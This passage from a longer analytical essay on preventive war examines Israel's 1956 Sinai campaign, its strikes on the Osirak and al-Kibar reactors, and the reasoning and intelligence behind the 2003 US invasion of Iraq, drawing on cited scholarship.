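Israel may have helped cause the shift. In February 1955 its troops raided an Egyptian army headquarters in Gaza. A speaker in The Jerusalem Fund's *Why Did the Drums of War Beat?* argues that the raid persuaded Nasser, who had wanted to concentrate on the economy, that he had to build up his army. The Jerusalem Fund is a pro-Palestinian advocacy group, but the argument is plausible. In *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*, Golani (2010) says Nasser had the broader aim of balancing his ties with the West against ties with the Soviet bloc.

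### A year of waiting

Moshe Dayan, the chief of Israel's general staff, wanted a war even before the Czech deal. In Golani's account, Dayan thought Israel was losing the deterrence it had won in 1948–49 and should fight a "second round" immediately, preferably against Egypt, its strongest enemy. He hoped victory would bring a peace treaty, safer borders and more water. Moshe Sharett, the prime minister until November 1955, believed the Arab states would eventually accept Israel if it stayed strong and did not start wars. In March 1955 he rejected a proposal by his defense minister, David Ben-Gurion, to seize the Gaza Strip.

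After the Czech arms deal, Dayan asked for an immediate invasion. Ben-Gurion, who replaced Sharett as prime minister, would not go that far, but he supported a smaller operation to open the Straits of Tiran, which connect Israel's southern port of Eilat to the Red Sea. Egypt had closed the straits to Israeli ships. According to *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010), the cabinet rejected this plan. In January 1956 the cabinet also opposed Ben-Gurion's suggestion of a preventive attack on Sinai before the Czech weapons arrived.

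Golani gives the cabinet less credit for delaying a preventive war. He writes that Ben-Gurion ruled out anything that could lead to war until Israel had a "counter arms deal," and that Sharett, by then foreign minister, took the blame. The cabinet and Ben-Gurion's own caution probably both held Israel back, since he could raise the idea of an attack and still doubt that the army was ready for one.

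Israel had difficulty finding weapons. The Eastern bloc had been its main supplier in 1948, as *Israel between East and West, 1948-1956* notes, but was now arming Egypt. At first, neither the United States nor France gave Israel what it wanted, and Levy thinks this strengthened the preventive motive. France then changed its position because it was fighting a rebellion in Algeria and believed that Nasser was the rebels' main supporter. On June 26, 1956, Dayan and Shimon Peres, the director-general of the Defense Ministry, signed a secret agreement with the French. France would supply modern aircraft and ground weapons, and Israel would provide intelligence and, if necessary, attack Egyptian targets. The first shipment under the agreement arrived on July 24.

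### The agreement at Sèvres

The United States had meanwhile tried to undo the Czech deal by telling Nasser that it would stop helping to pay for a dam at Aswan unless he backed out. In Chadefaux's terms, this was an attempt to bargain over power. Nasser refused, and the United States withdrew its money on July 19. A week later he nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal.

Britain and France began planning an invasion. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, said he would not let another Hitler grow dangerously powerful, which was itself a preventive argument. But the United States opposed a war and Eden's legal advisers told him he had no lawful grounds for one, so he and the French needed a pretext.

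Ben-Gurion met French ministers and the British foreign secretary at Sèvres, outside Paris, between October 22 and 24. He suspected that Britain would use an Israeli attack as its excuse and then abandon Israel. To reduce this risk, Dayan proposed that Israel land a small force near the canal and that Britain and France then order both sides to pull back ten miles. Israel would comply and Egypt would presumably refuse. The Israeli army would invade the rest of Sinai only when British and French aircraft were attacking Egypt. If they never came, Israel could withdraw the force and call the landing a reprisal raid. France also promised to guard Israel's coast and to station planes and pilots in Israel.

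The British air attack began late, and an Israeli commander who did not know the details of the agreement sent his troops into Sinai early. Neither mistake hurt Israel much. Egypt had reduced its forces in Sinai to prepare for a British and French landing farther west, and by November 6 Israel held the whole peninsula east of the canal zone.

### Why attack after the French arms arrived?

Israel waited to attack until French arms deliveries had begun to correct its shortage of weapons relative to Egypt. If it was acting out of fear of Egypt's growing strength, those deliveries should have made war less likely.

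The bargaining model suggests why they did not. Suppose, for illustration, that Israel's chance of winning is 0.5 in late 1955. It rises to 0.8 a year later, with French arms and two allies, then falls to 0.6 once the allies have gone home and Egypt has learned to use its new equipment. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9 and war costs of 0.2, fighting in 1955 is worth 3.0 to Israel. Waiting a year and then fighting is worth at least 5.4, so Israel waits. In 1956 fighting is worth 6.0, while waiting longer is worth at most 4.6, even if Egypt concedes everything for a year, so Israel attacks. If the French arms had raised its chance to 0.6 and kept it there, fighting would have been worth only 4.0 and a deal could have prevented the war.

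In 1955 nobody in Israel could have counted on British and French help, so the example is more useful for explaining when Israel attacked than for describing what it had planned. But Israel's advantage in October 1956 was clearly temporary. Britain and France might have settled with Egypt by the spring. Golani writes that Egypt's army in Sinai had not yet begun using even the small part of the Czech weapons that had arrived.

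In *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, Laron uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports that confirm Egypt was having serious trouble absorbing its new weapons. This counts against what he describes as the usual view, that Israel attacked because it feared an impending Egyptian attack, which would have made the war preemptive. A preventive motive fits the reports better, because a rival that cannot yet use its new weapons is easier to defeat now than later.

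The French arms also put Israel under an obligation to France. Golani thinks that when France asked Israel to consider action against Egypt, Israel could not have refused even if it had wanted to. That seems too strong, since Israel bargained hard at Sèvres, but refusing would have put its most important source of weapons at risk.

### How much did the Czech deal explain?

Levy and Gochal (2001) conclude in *Democracy and Preventive War* that the preventive motive was necessary for the war but that other conditions were necessary too. The 13 months between the Czech arms deal and the attack are good evidence for the second point. The motive was there from the start, but the cabinet went to war only once Israel had both weapons and allies.

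It is harder to establish whether Israel would have attacked without the preventive motive. Dayan wanted a war anyway, and Israel could have joined the British and French to open the straits or stop the raids. But the government had refused to seize even Gaza before the Czech deal. In October 1955 almost every member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, treated the coming growth in Egyptian power as a grave threat. Without that threat, the cabinet would probably not have approved an operation much larger than the several it had resisted.

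The border raids explain less about the timing of Israel's attack. Palestinian fighters known as fedayeen attacked southern Israel from Gaza and Sinai, which made Israelis more willing to fight. But border violence had gone on since 1949. Dayan had also tried to exploit it by pressing for harsher reprisals, which he hoped would provoke a war with Egypt.

Domestic politics may explain who wanted war. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) describes a "war coalition" of Ben-Gurion, the bosses of his Mapai party and the army, each hoping to advance its own aims by fighting. The Czech arms deal did not create this coalition, which took shape from 1953 onward. Some members' aims went well beyond Egypt's weapons. Quillette (2026) lists 1956 among three wars that Israel planned in an attempt to rearrange the regional order.

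A settlement might have removed Israel's motive, and an American envoy, Robert Anderson, shuttled between Jerusalem and Cairo in 1956 to seek one. Nasser indicated to him that Egypt and Israel had no real quarrel, but that he would be killed if he made peace. If that was true, Israel could not have relied on an Egyptian promise of restraint, even if Nasser made it sincerely.

### Do democracies fight preventive wars?

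The political scientist Randall Schweller claimed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that leaders of declining authoritarian states preferred preventive war, but that "no democracy has ever initiated such a war." He claimed that democracies instead accommodated the rising state, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces, depending on the rising state's type of government.

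Schweller expects public opinion and democratic institutions to discourage a preventive war against a strong state but not against a weak one, because elected leaders have to worry about the cost. He cites Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, who said that campaigning for rearmament against Germany in the 1930s would have lost him the election. Voters who would not pay for rearmament would hardly have supported starting a war. Schweller also cites a moral objection from Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, who thought Western publics could accept war only as a natural catastrophe or "the evil deed of another nation."

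Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt looks like a counterexample to the claim that democracies do not wage preventive wars against comparable rivals, unless Israel was not a democracy, the war was not preventive, or Egypt was not a comparable rival.

Michael Desch, another political scientist, calls Israel's decision autocratic because a few men made it in secret. Reiter answers that the cabinet had blocked Ben-Gurion before and voted for this war, and that every opposition party except the Communists supported it. Secrecy protected a plan that depended on surprise. Reiter is convincing about the cabinet and the parties, but the public had less say. The army massed troops near Jordan to mislead Israelis as well as Americans. The government presented the invasion as retaliation for terrorism, the kind of enemy misdeed that Morgenthau thought Israelis would need, so they never had to approve a war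 described to them as preventive.

Some Israelis openly called for preventive war, including the moderate labor newspaper *Davar*. Ben-Gurion saw it as a way to save lives, because Israel could destroy Egyptian bombers on the ground before they reached Israeli cities. Concern about casualties can therefore lead a democratic leader to attack early, which Schweller's argument about cost does not allow for. In the United States, too, the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* finds that support for striking first rises when people consider a specific threat.

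Carnegie Council's *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* (2003) calls the coming invasion of Iraq the first preventive war actually fought by a democracy, which leaves out Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign. If Israel were excluded because it had several motives, most authoritarian cases would have to be excluded too, including Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941.

The third defense is the best. Egypt was a larger country with better weapons on order, but in October 1956 its army was unprepared and Israel had two major powers on its side. So the war does not show that a democracy would attack an equally strong rival without allies.

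In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), Levy considers Schweller's claim too strong but finds it plausible that democracies are less likely than other states to fight preventive wars. The Israeli case supports this weaker claim, since ministers helped delay the war for a year. It also fits Reiter's own theory that elected leaders start wars only when they are confident of winning, because they could lose their jobs after a defeat. On that view, a democracy may stop holding back once an ally or a surprise attack improves its odds.

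### What Israel gained and lost

*A Surprise Out of Zion?* (Bass 2015) describes President Eisenhower as caught unawares by Israel's attack. American and Soviet pressure stopped the British and French on November 7, and their last troops left Egypt in December. Israel tried to keep part of Sinai, but Eisenhower threatened to cut off all economic aid and end the tax exemption of the main American charity that raised money for Israel. In February 1957, his secretary of state also threatened sanctions through the United Nations, according to the Washington Institute. Israel completed its withdrawal in March.

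Israel withdrew with some gains. United Nations troops moved into Sinai and Gaza, which made southern Israel safer from raids, and the United States guaranteed free passage to Eilat. France continued to supply arms and helped Israel build its nuclear reactor at Dimona. Azure, an Israeli journal, also counts the destruction of the Egyptian army as a gain.

Azure quotes the historian Avi Shlaim's opposing view that Israel "paid a heavy political price" for joining the colonial powers, because Arabs could now call it a bridgehead of Western imperialism. Golani finds that Israel's relations with many African and Asian countries improved, and eventually its relations with Washington did too. Shlaim's argument is stronger for the Arab world, where Nasser's prestige and Soviet influence both grew after he kept the canal and survived an attack by three countries.

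The Soviet Union went on arming Egypt, so the war only delayed the shift in power. According to Shalom (2018), Israel's ability to deter its neighbors gradually eroded after Ben-Gurion resigned in June 1963. In May 1967 Nasser closed the Straits of Tiran again and told his troops in Sinai that Egypt's forces were now sufficient. Israel attacked on June 5, ten years after withdrawing from Sinai.

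## Did bombing reactors in Iraq and Syria stop their nuclear programs?

Israel's air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria took only a few aircraft and a few minutes. On June 7, 1981, Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Iraq then started a secret and much larger program, and was probably a few years from a bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 ended the effort. On September 6, 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, and Syria apparently never tried again.

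### How much plutonium could Osirak have made?

A reactor produces plutonium when natural uranium absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant can then separate the plutonium for a bomb. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Iraq first asked France for a reactor type that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed in 1975 to sell a research reactor that was much less suited to making plutonium. To get plutonium from it, Iraq would have had to load natural uranium into empty positions in the core or surround the core with a "blanket" of uranium.

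Estimates of the reactor's plutonium yield differed widely. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimate comes from *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), which considered what Iraq could do if France rebuilt the reactor. Reiter compiled the others. The last column assumes 5 kg of plutonium per bomb, which is Reiter's figure for a very sophisticated design that Iraq may not have been able to build.

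| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, uranium in the core only | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| CIA, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | 6 months |

Iraq could have reached these figures only if nobody stopped it. Osirak was under safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, and French technicians worked at the site and filed daily reports. Reiter notes that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. The CIA thought Iraq would find it very difficult to hide a blanket. Iraq would also have needed about six loads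 of fuel instead of the usual three or four, and France, the only supplier, could have stopped providing them.

Iraq could also have tried to make a bomb from the fuel itself. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent uranium-235, the form used in bombs. That is about half of what the IAEA considers enough for one weapon. The French also took secret technical measures to make the fuel harder to misuse, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq’s Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints a study by the US National Security Archive.

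The safeguards had weaknesses. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months after an Iranian air raid in 1980, although some French technicians stayed and the agency later accounted for all the fuel. Iraq's agreement to let French technicians inspect the site was due to end in 1989. Inspections also could not stop Iraqi scientists from learning. The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it later acquired a better reactor without safeguards. Israel therefore had good reason to fear that Iraq would eventually get a bomb, though not to expect one from Osirak soon.

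### Israel's decision in 1981

Before bombing Iraq's reactor in 1981, Israel asked France and the United States to halt its construction, without success, as Fields recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (2025). In April 1979, Israeli agents bombed the reactor's core at a French port but only damaged it. Israel had also suggested joint strikes to Iran in 1977, according to political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, but Iran was not interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Iranian aircraft then bombed the site, with little effect.

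Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin believed that an Iraqi bomb would mean another Holocaust. But Mossad chief Yitzhak Hofi, military intelligence chief Yehoshua Sagi and Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin all opposed bombing Iraq's reactor. Estimates of how long Iraq needed to build a bomb ranged from a year or two to ten years, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*. In October 1980, the cabinet voted ten to six to approve an attack in principle.

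Begin postponed the attack in May 1981 after Shimon Peres, the opposition leader, urged him to wait. France was electing a new president, François Mitterrand, who might change its policy on Iraq. But on May 26 Mitterrand's foreign minister said that France would honor its existing agreements. Most Israeli ministers learned that the attack was under way only when Begin summoned them to his house on the afternoon of June 7 (Kroeger, 1981, *Recap of Israel’s Attack on Iraq’s Nuclear Reactor*).

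Begin's main argument for acting that summer was that Iraq would soon load the reactor with fuel, after which bombing it could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This gave Israel a deadline, though the date was disputed. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in 1982, rejected the claim about fallout. Begin also faced an election on June 30, which his party won. The election may have influenced the date of the raid, but it can't explain why the cabinet had approved an attack eight months earlier.

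The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. On June 19 the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned it, said that Iraq deserved compensation, and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under safeguards. The IAEA's member states suspended technical aid to Israel. The United States voted for the resolution and held back a delivery of F-16s for only a few months. Secretary of State Alexander Haig wanted to condemn Israel harshly and "draw the line on punishment," according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. Reagan's aides had discovered that Israel had clearly signaled its intentions to the previous administration.

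### What Iraq did after the raid

The CIA called the raid a significant setback. Iraq had lost its quickest ways to get material for a bomb, and France never rebuilt the reactor. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter discusses, thinks the raid kept Iraq from having a bomb by 1991 because it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium. Enriching uranium requires separating two nearly identical forms of the metal, and Iraq struggled with the engineering.

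Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, uses new Iraqi sources and agrees that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and harder route. But she also finds that it started a secret weapons program where none had existed, which she considers the more important effect.

In her account, Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before the raid was "both directionless and disorganized." Three months after the raid, Saddam Hussein released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979. Saddam told him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and would build a nuclear weapon in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked elsewhere.

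Iraqi scientists who say that Israel's attack started the weapons program have an interest in presenting their earlier work as peaceful. In 1975 Saddam had publicly described the French deal as the first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. Reiter reports that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb, but his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability is in doubt. The safest conclusion is that Saddam already wanted a bomb in 1981 but had not yet organized a serious attempt to build one.

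Iraq's nuclear program is commonly said to have grown from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. Reiter takes these figures from Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza. A senior Iraqi defector called Hamza a "professional liar," and David Albright, a former weapons inspector who had written an article with Hamza, concluded that Hamza had started to exaggerate. Reiter gives no year for the later totals, so it is unclear how quickly the program grew. +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi* quotes Bob Woodward's figure of 5,000 people, while the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money. The program clearly became much larger, but none of these numbers is precise.

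The extra effort did not produce quick results. In June 1983 the CIA still could not identify a weapons program. Iraq may have hidden it well, but the program also progressed slowly. Fields writes that it advanced fitfully until 1987. The final report of the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion, dates the secret enrichment program to the mid-1980s, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

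When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected Iraq to have enough uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. Albright estimated that it would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997. American bombing in 1991 missed some facilities, partly because the United States did not know they existed. UN inspectors found and dismantled the program after the war.

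Israel's raid on Osirak closed a slow and closely watched route to plutonium, but it probably did not delay Iraq's first bomb by much and may have brought it closer. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier. Reiter argues convincingly, however, that Iraq would probably not have had a bomb in 1991 even without the raid. Iraqi scientists had still not solved several problems of bomb design by then, such as how to shape the explosives that compress the core. They would have faced the same problems with plutonium, probably with far fewer people working on them.

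Some recent accounts still treat the Osirak raid as a success. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (2025) says the strikes on Iraq and Syria both set back nuclear programs. That is defensible for Iraq if it refers only to the Osirak project. The BESA Center's *The Israel–Iran War* goes further, saying neither country successfully restarted its program, which is hard to reconcile with what inspectors found in Iraq in 1991.

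The raid also made Iraq's nuclear program harder to monitor. Israel destroyed a reactor where foreign technicians worked, and Iraq replaced it with workshops that no outsiders visited. In Debs and Monteiro's model of arming, the danger of war comes from weapons programs that a rival cannot observe.

### The reactor in Syria

Al-Kibar was more dangerous than Osirak in one respect, because no inspectors were there. Syria had not told the IAEA about the reactor, which it was building with North Korean help. The reactor was the same type as the one at Yongbyon that made plutonium for North Korea's bombs. Israel obtained photographs from inside the building in early 2007 and showed them to the United States. American officials published some of the evidence in April 2008 and pointed out that the site had no power lines to carry electricity away.

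Syria bulldozed the site after the strike, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. Inspectors who visited in 2008 still found particles of processed uranium, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. The evidence that Syria had a complete weapons program was weaker, because American intelligence had found no plant for separating plutonium.

Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, asked President George W. Bush to bomb Syria's reactor. In his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, Bush writes that the Air Force could have destroyed it easily. He refused because attacking a sovereign country without warning or a public justification "would create severe blowback." The lack of firm evidence of a weapons program also mattered to Bush, whose government had invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. He preferred to expose the reactor and demand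 that Syria dismantle it.

Olmert thought this would give Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, time to start the reactor. Bombing it after that could have contaminated the Euphrates River, which runs beside the site. Begin had faced a similar deadline in 1981, but Olmert had better evidence that his target was meant to produce plutonium.

Begin had announced his raid publicly, but Olmert's government said nothing about its own, and Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018. Israeli leaders hoped that Assad would find it easier not to retaliate if he wasn't publicly humiliated. Assad said that Israel had hit an unused military building, and he did not strike back. Israel's silence probably helped, but Assad's armed forces were also much weaker than Israel's, and a war would have drawn attention to the reactor he was hiding. Few governments condemned Israel, which led some observers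 to conclude that other governments secretly welcomed the attack.

### Why Syria did not start again

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the target's program is. A country in the early stages may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may struggle to find a supplier. A country that can already make its own nuclear material can recover faster and has more reason to build a bomb. Syria fits the first description well, since it depended on North Korea.

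Technical progress alone cannot explain why Iraq and Syria reacted differently to the strikes, because the CIA described Iraq's program as rudimentary just before the 1981 raid. Iraq had oil income and a leader willing to spend heavily on the program even during a war with Iran. Syria was poorer, and after the strike the IAEA was asking about its nuclear activities. In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), Braut-Hegghammer argues that personal dictators in weak states usually lack the institutions to manage a weapons program, even with foreign help. She expected Assad to fail if he tried to revive Syria's program.

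Civil war then made a new attempt much harder. American officials estimated in 2007 that a replacement reactor would take three to six years to build and another year to make enough plutonium for a bomb. Even if Syria had started at once, it would not have had the plutonium until between late 2011 and late 2014, after the civil war began in March 2011. The Islamic State, a jihadist group, later captured the area around al-Kibar. The strike therefore delayed Syria's program long enough for other events to remove the threat. No one can know what Assad would have done in a peaceful Syria.

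### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) compares these two strikes with others. It counts an attack if a state used force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons program to delay the target's acquisition of a bomb. It identifies 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and divides them into those in peacetime and those during a war between states.

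In "Attacking the Atom" (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann find that peacetime attacks delayed the target's program, but only modestly. Wartime attacks achieved less, because they often missed or because the attacker did not know where the important facilities were. For example, a British commando raid in 1942 failed to reach a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear program. Allied aircraft bombed the plant a year later but set back production by only a few months.

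The finding about peacetime attacks rests on very few cases. Fuhrmann's survey describes only four outside a full-scale war: Israel's two raids and the strikes on Iraq by the United States in 1993 and by the United States and Britain in 1998. By 1993 Iraq had lost a war and was under UN inspection, so the last two cases are weak evidence of how an undefeated country would respond.

Classifying the attacks also requires judgments about motive. Iraq bombed an unfinished Iranian nuclear power plant at Bushehr several times in the 1980s, but Fuhrmann describes those raids as part of a wider campaign against economic targets. Any estimate of delay depends on a guess about how fast the program would have advanced without the attack, which is what scholars dispute about Osirak. A modest delay is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's finding, since a strike can slow a country down at first and still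 make it more determined.

Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attacker has the weakest legal case and can expect the most criticism. Criticism may not deter governments much, however, according to their separate study of when states attack, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*.

### What made the strikes possible

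Iraq's and Syria's plans for plutonium each depended on one reactor. Both reactors stood above ground, and neither was operating yet, so Israel could destroy years of work with a single raid on each.

Neither country could replace its reactor without foreign help. The CIA thought France would need one to three years to rebuild Osirak, but France declined. Iraq tried to design its own reactor from 1985, partly with equipment salvaged from the ruins, but never got past theoretical studies. It made progress only after it turned to enrichment, which it could pursue by several methods in many smaller buildings.

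Retaliation was also weak. Iraq was already fighting Iran, and no major Arab state used force against Israel in response, as The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* notes. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union would help. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991, almost ten years after the Israeli strike, but they missed.

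Governments learned from the 1981 strike on Osirak to disperse and hide their nuclear facilities. Reiter lists Iraq, North Korea and Iran among those that did so. Iran eventually had key installations at more than half a dozen sites, some of them buried, according to the Washington Institute.

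## Why did the United States invade Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have?

On March 20, 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to overthrow Saddam Hussein. They accused him of keeping chemical and biological weapons and working on a nuclear one, but after the war they found no stockpiles and no active program. The accusation was believable because Iraq had built a secret nuclear program after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. Inspectors dismantled that program after the Gulf War of 1991 but left Iraq in December 1998. For nearly four years afterward, outsiders had little way to tell whether Saddam had restarted it.

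### Prevention under the name of preemption

President George W. Bush set out the reasoning for such a war in his *Graduation Speech at West Point* (June 2002). He argued that the threat of retaliation means nothing to terrorists who have no country to defend, and that containment fails when dictators can secretly give them weapons. He also said that the United States could not trust tyrants who sign nonproliferation treaties and then break them, which is a version of the commitment problem. "If we wait for threats to fully materialize," he said, "we will have waited too long." He did not name Iraq, but the Washington Examiner's *Bush's Big Speech* took him to mean Iraq.

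Bush called this "pre-emptive action," and his government repeated the argument in its September 2002 National Security Strategy. The chapter on weapons, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, acknowledged that lawyers had often required an imminent threat, usually a visible mobilization of enemy forces, before a state could strike first. It proposed to "adapt" this idea because terrorists and hostile states could hide their weapons and use them without warning. The United States would therefore act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack."

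This policy became known as the Bush Doctrine. It used the word "preemption" but covered preventive war, because it did not require signs that an attack was near. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bush and Preventive War* (2007), all presidents had reserved the right to preempt an urgent threat, but Bush also claimed a right to disarm an enemy whose weapons might threaten America in the future.

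The same chapter also gives a more traditional reason for fighting, which is that hostile states wanted these weapons to overcome American superiority in conventional forces and keep the United States from stopping their aggression against neighbors. The declining state in Fearon's model fears this kind of loss of leverage, which does not depend on terrorists.

### What September 11 changed

The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed almost 3,000 people and, as Bush told the West Point graduates, cost less than a single tank. After the attacks, American leaders would accept less risk, even though Iraq's weapons had not changed as a result. According to *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (Butt, 2019), American intelligence agencies did not count Iraq among their five most pressing concerns even in early 2002.

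Suppose a hostile state with a nuclear weapon would do the United States 100 units of harm, and a war to stop it would do 20. War is worthwhile only if the chance that the state is building a weapon is above 20 percent. If leaders come to think the harm from a weapon would be 400 units, because terrorists might get it, the threshold falls to 5 percent without any new evidence about the program.

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) argues that the United States invaded when it did because, after September 11, its leaders expected worse consequences from an Iraqi bomb and had less faith that their intelligence agencies would warn them in time. The paper connects this to the "one percent doctrine" associated with Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the government should treat an unlikely catastrophe as if it were certain. The doctrine is dangerous because it applies only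 to the risks of doing nothing, and the chance that the invasion itself would go catastrophically wrong was well above one percent.

### The estimate, the inspectors and the findings

In September 2002, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the intelligence agencies for a formal estimate of Iraq's weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. The White House had not requested one. In the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They judged with moderate confidence that it had no nuclear weapon yet but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. They also said Iraq could build one within a year if it obtained bomb material abroad.

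UN inspectors returned on November 27, 2002. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States led, published its main postwar report in 2004.

| Subject | Agencies, October 2002 | Inspectors, March 2003 | Iraq Survey Group, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear program | Most agencies: restarted around 1998 | No evidence of a revival | Ended in 1991; no concerted effort to restart it |
| Aluminum tubes | Most agencies: for centrifuges | No sign that they were for centrifuges | Most likely for rockets |
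| Uranium from abroad | Reports of attempts to buy it in Africa | No sign of attempts since 1990 | No evidence of attempts after 1991 |
| Chemical weapons | Probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Some empty munitions; old stocks not fully accounted for | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stocks in 1991; a few old munitions remained |
| Biological weapons | Active program with mobile laboratories | No mobile laboratories found; questions about anthrax still open | No evidence of plans for a new program after 1996 |
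| Missiles | Ranges beyond the UN limit of 150 km | Confirmed for one type, which Iraq had begun to destroy | Confirmed |

The agencies were therefore right about the missiles but wrong about almost everything else. One of the officials responsible later insisted, in remarks reprinted by ProCon, that the way they reached their judgments was sound. At the time, however, the State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear program, and Energy Department experts thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges.

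The agencies also admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programs. The public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out that admission and stated the opening judgment as fact. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* later printed the fuller text with the missing words marked.

The estimate also gave little support to the fear that Iraq would arm terrorists. The agencies thought Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States because exposure would give Washington a stronger reason for war. They thought he might help al-Qaeda if he became desperate enough, and would probably attempt attacks on American soil if he feared an invasion that threatened his rule. The agencies had low confidence in these judgments, but if the judgments were right, invading Iraq would increase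 the danger that most worried Bush.

By early March 2003 the UN inspection commission had made more than 550 visits, all without notice, and the IAEA had made another 218. According to the United Nations (2003) record, the two chief inspectors gave the Security Council different assessments on March 7. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported no sign of a revived nuclear program and said Iraqi industry had decayed too far to support one easily. In January he had said he expected to give "credible assurance" on this within a few months, according to UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003). Hans Blix, who oversaw the inspections for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, was more cautious. Iraq gave his teams prompt access to sites, but its December declaration had contained no new evidence, and only 10 of the 38 people he had asked to interview in private had agreed to his terms. He wanted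 months to finish, rather than weeks or years.

The nuclear question was therefore close to settled, while the others remained open. It mattered most for a preventive war because only a nuclear weapon would have greatly changed the balance of power. Iraq had chemical weapons in 1991 and still lost the Gulf War badly. Even on the agencies' mistaken assumptions, Iraq was probably at least four years from making a bomb without outside help, so a few more months of inspections would have added little risk.

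The best argument for haste is that Iraq was cooperating only because an army was waiting on its border, and the United States could not keep an invasion force there indefinitely. Blix credited Iraq's openness partly to "strong outside pressure." But this doesn't explain why the United States did so little to help the inspectors. Butt reports that the inspectors asked for the locations of suspected sites, and the United States gave them only about three dozen. According to UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told*, IAEA inspectors left Iraq on March 17, still without evidence of a nuclear program.

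### Why did Saddam not prove that he had disarmed?

Iraq denied having the weapons but could not easily prove it, because in the summer of 1991 it had destroyed many of them without inspectors present. It later proposed to measure how much anthrax it had destroyed, but Blix warned that the results would be open to interpretation. He also thought Iraq could do more. It had given him the names of people who took part in the destruction, so he reasoned that it must also have records of the quantities.

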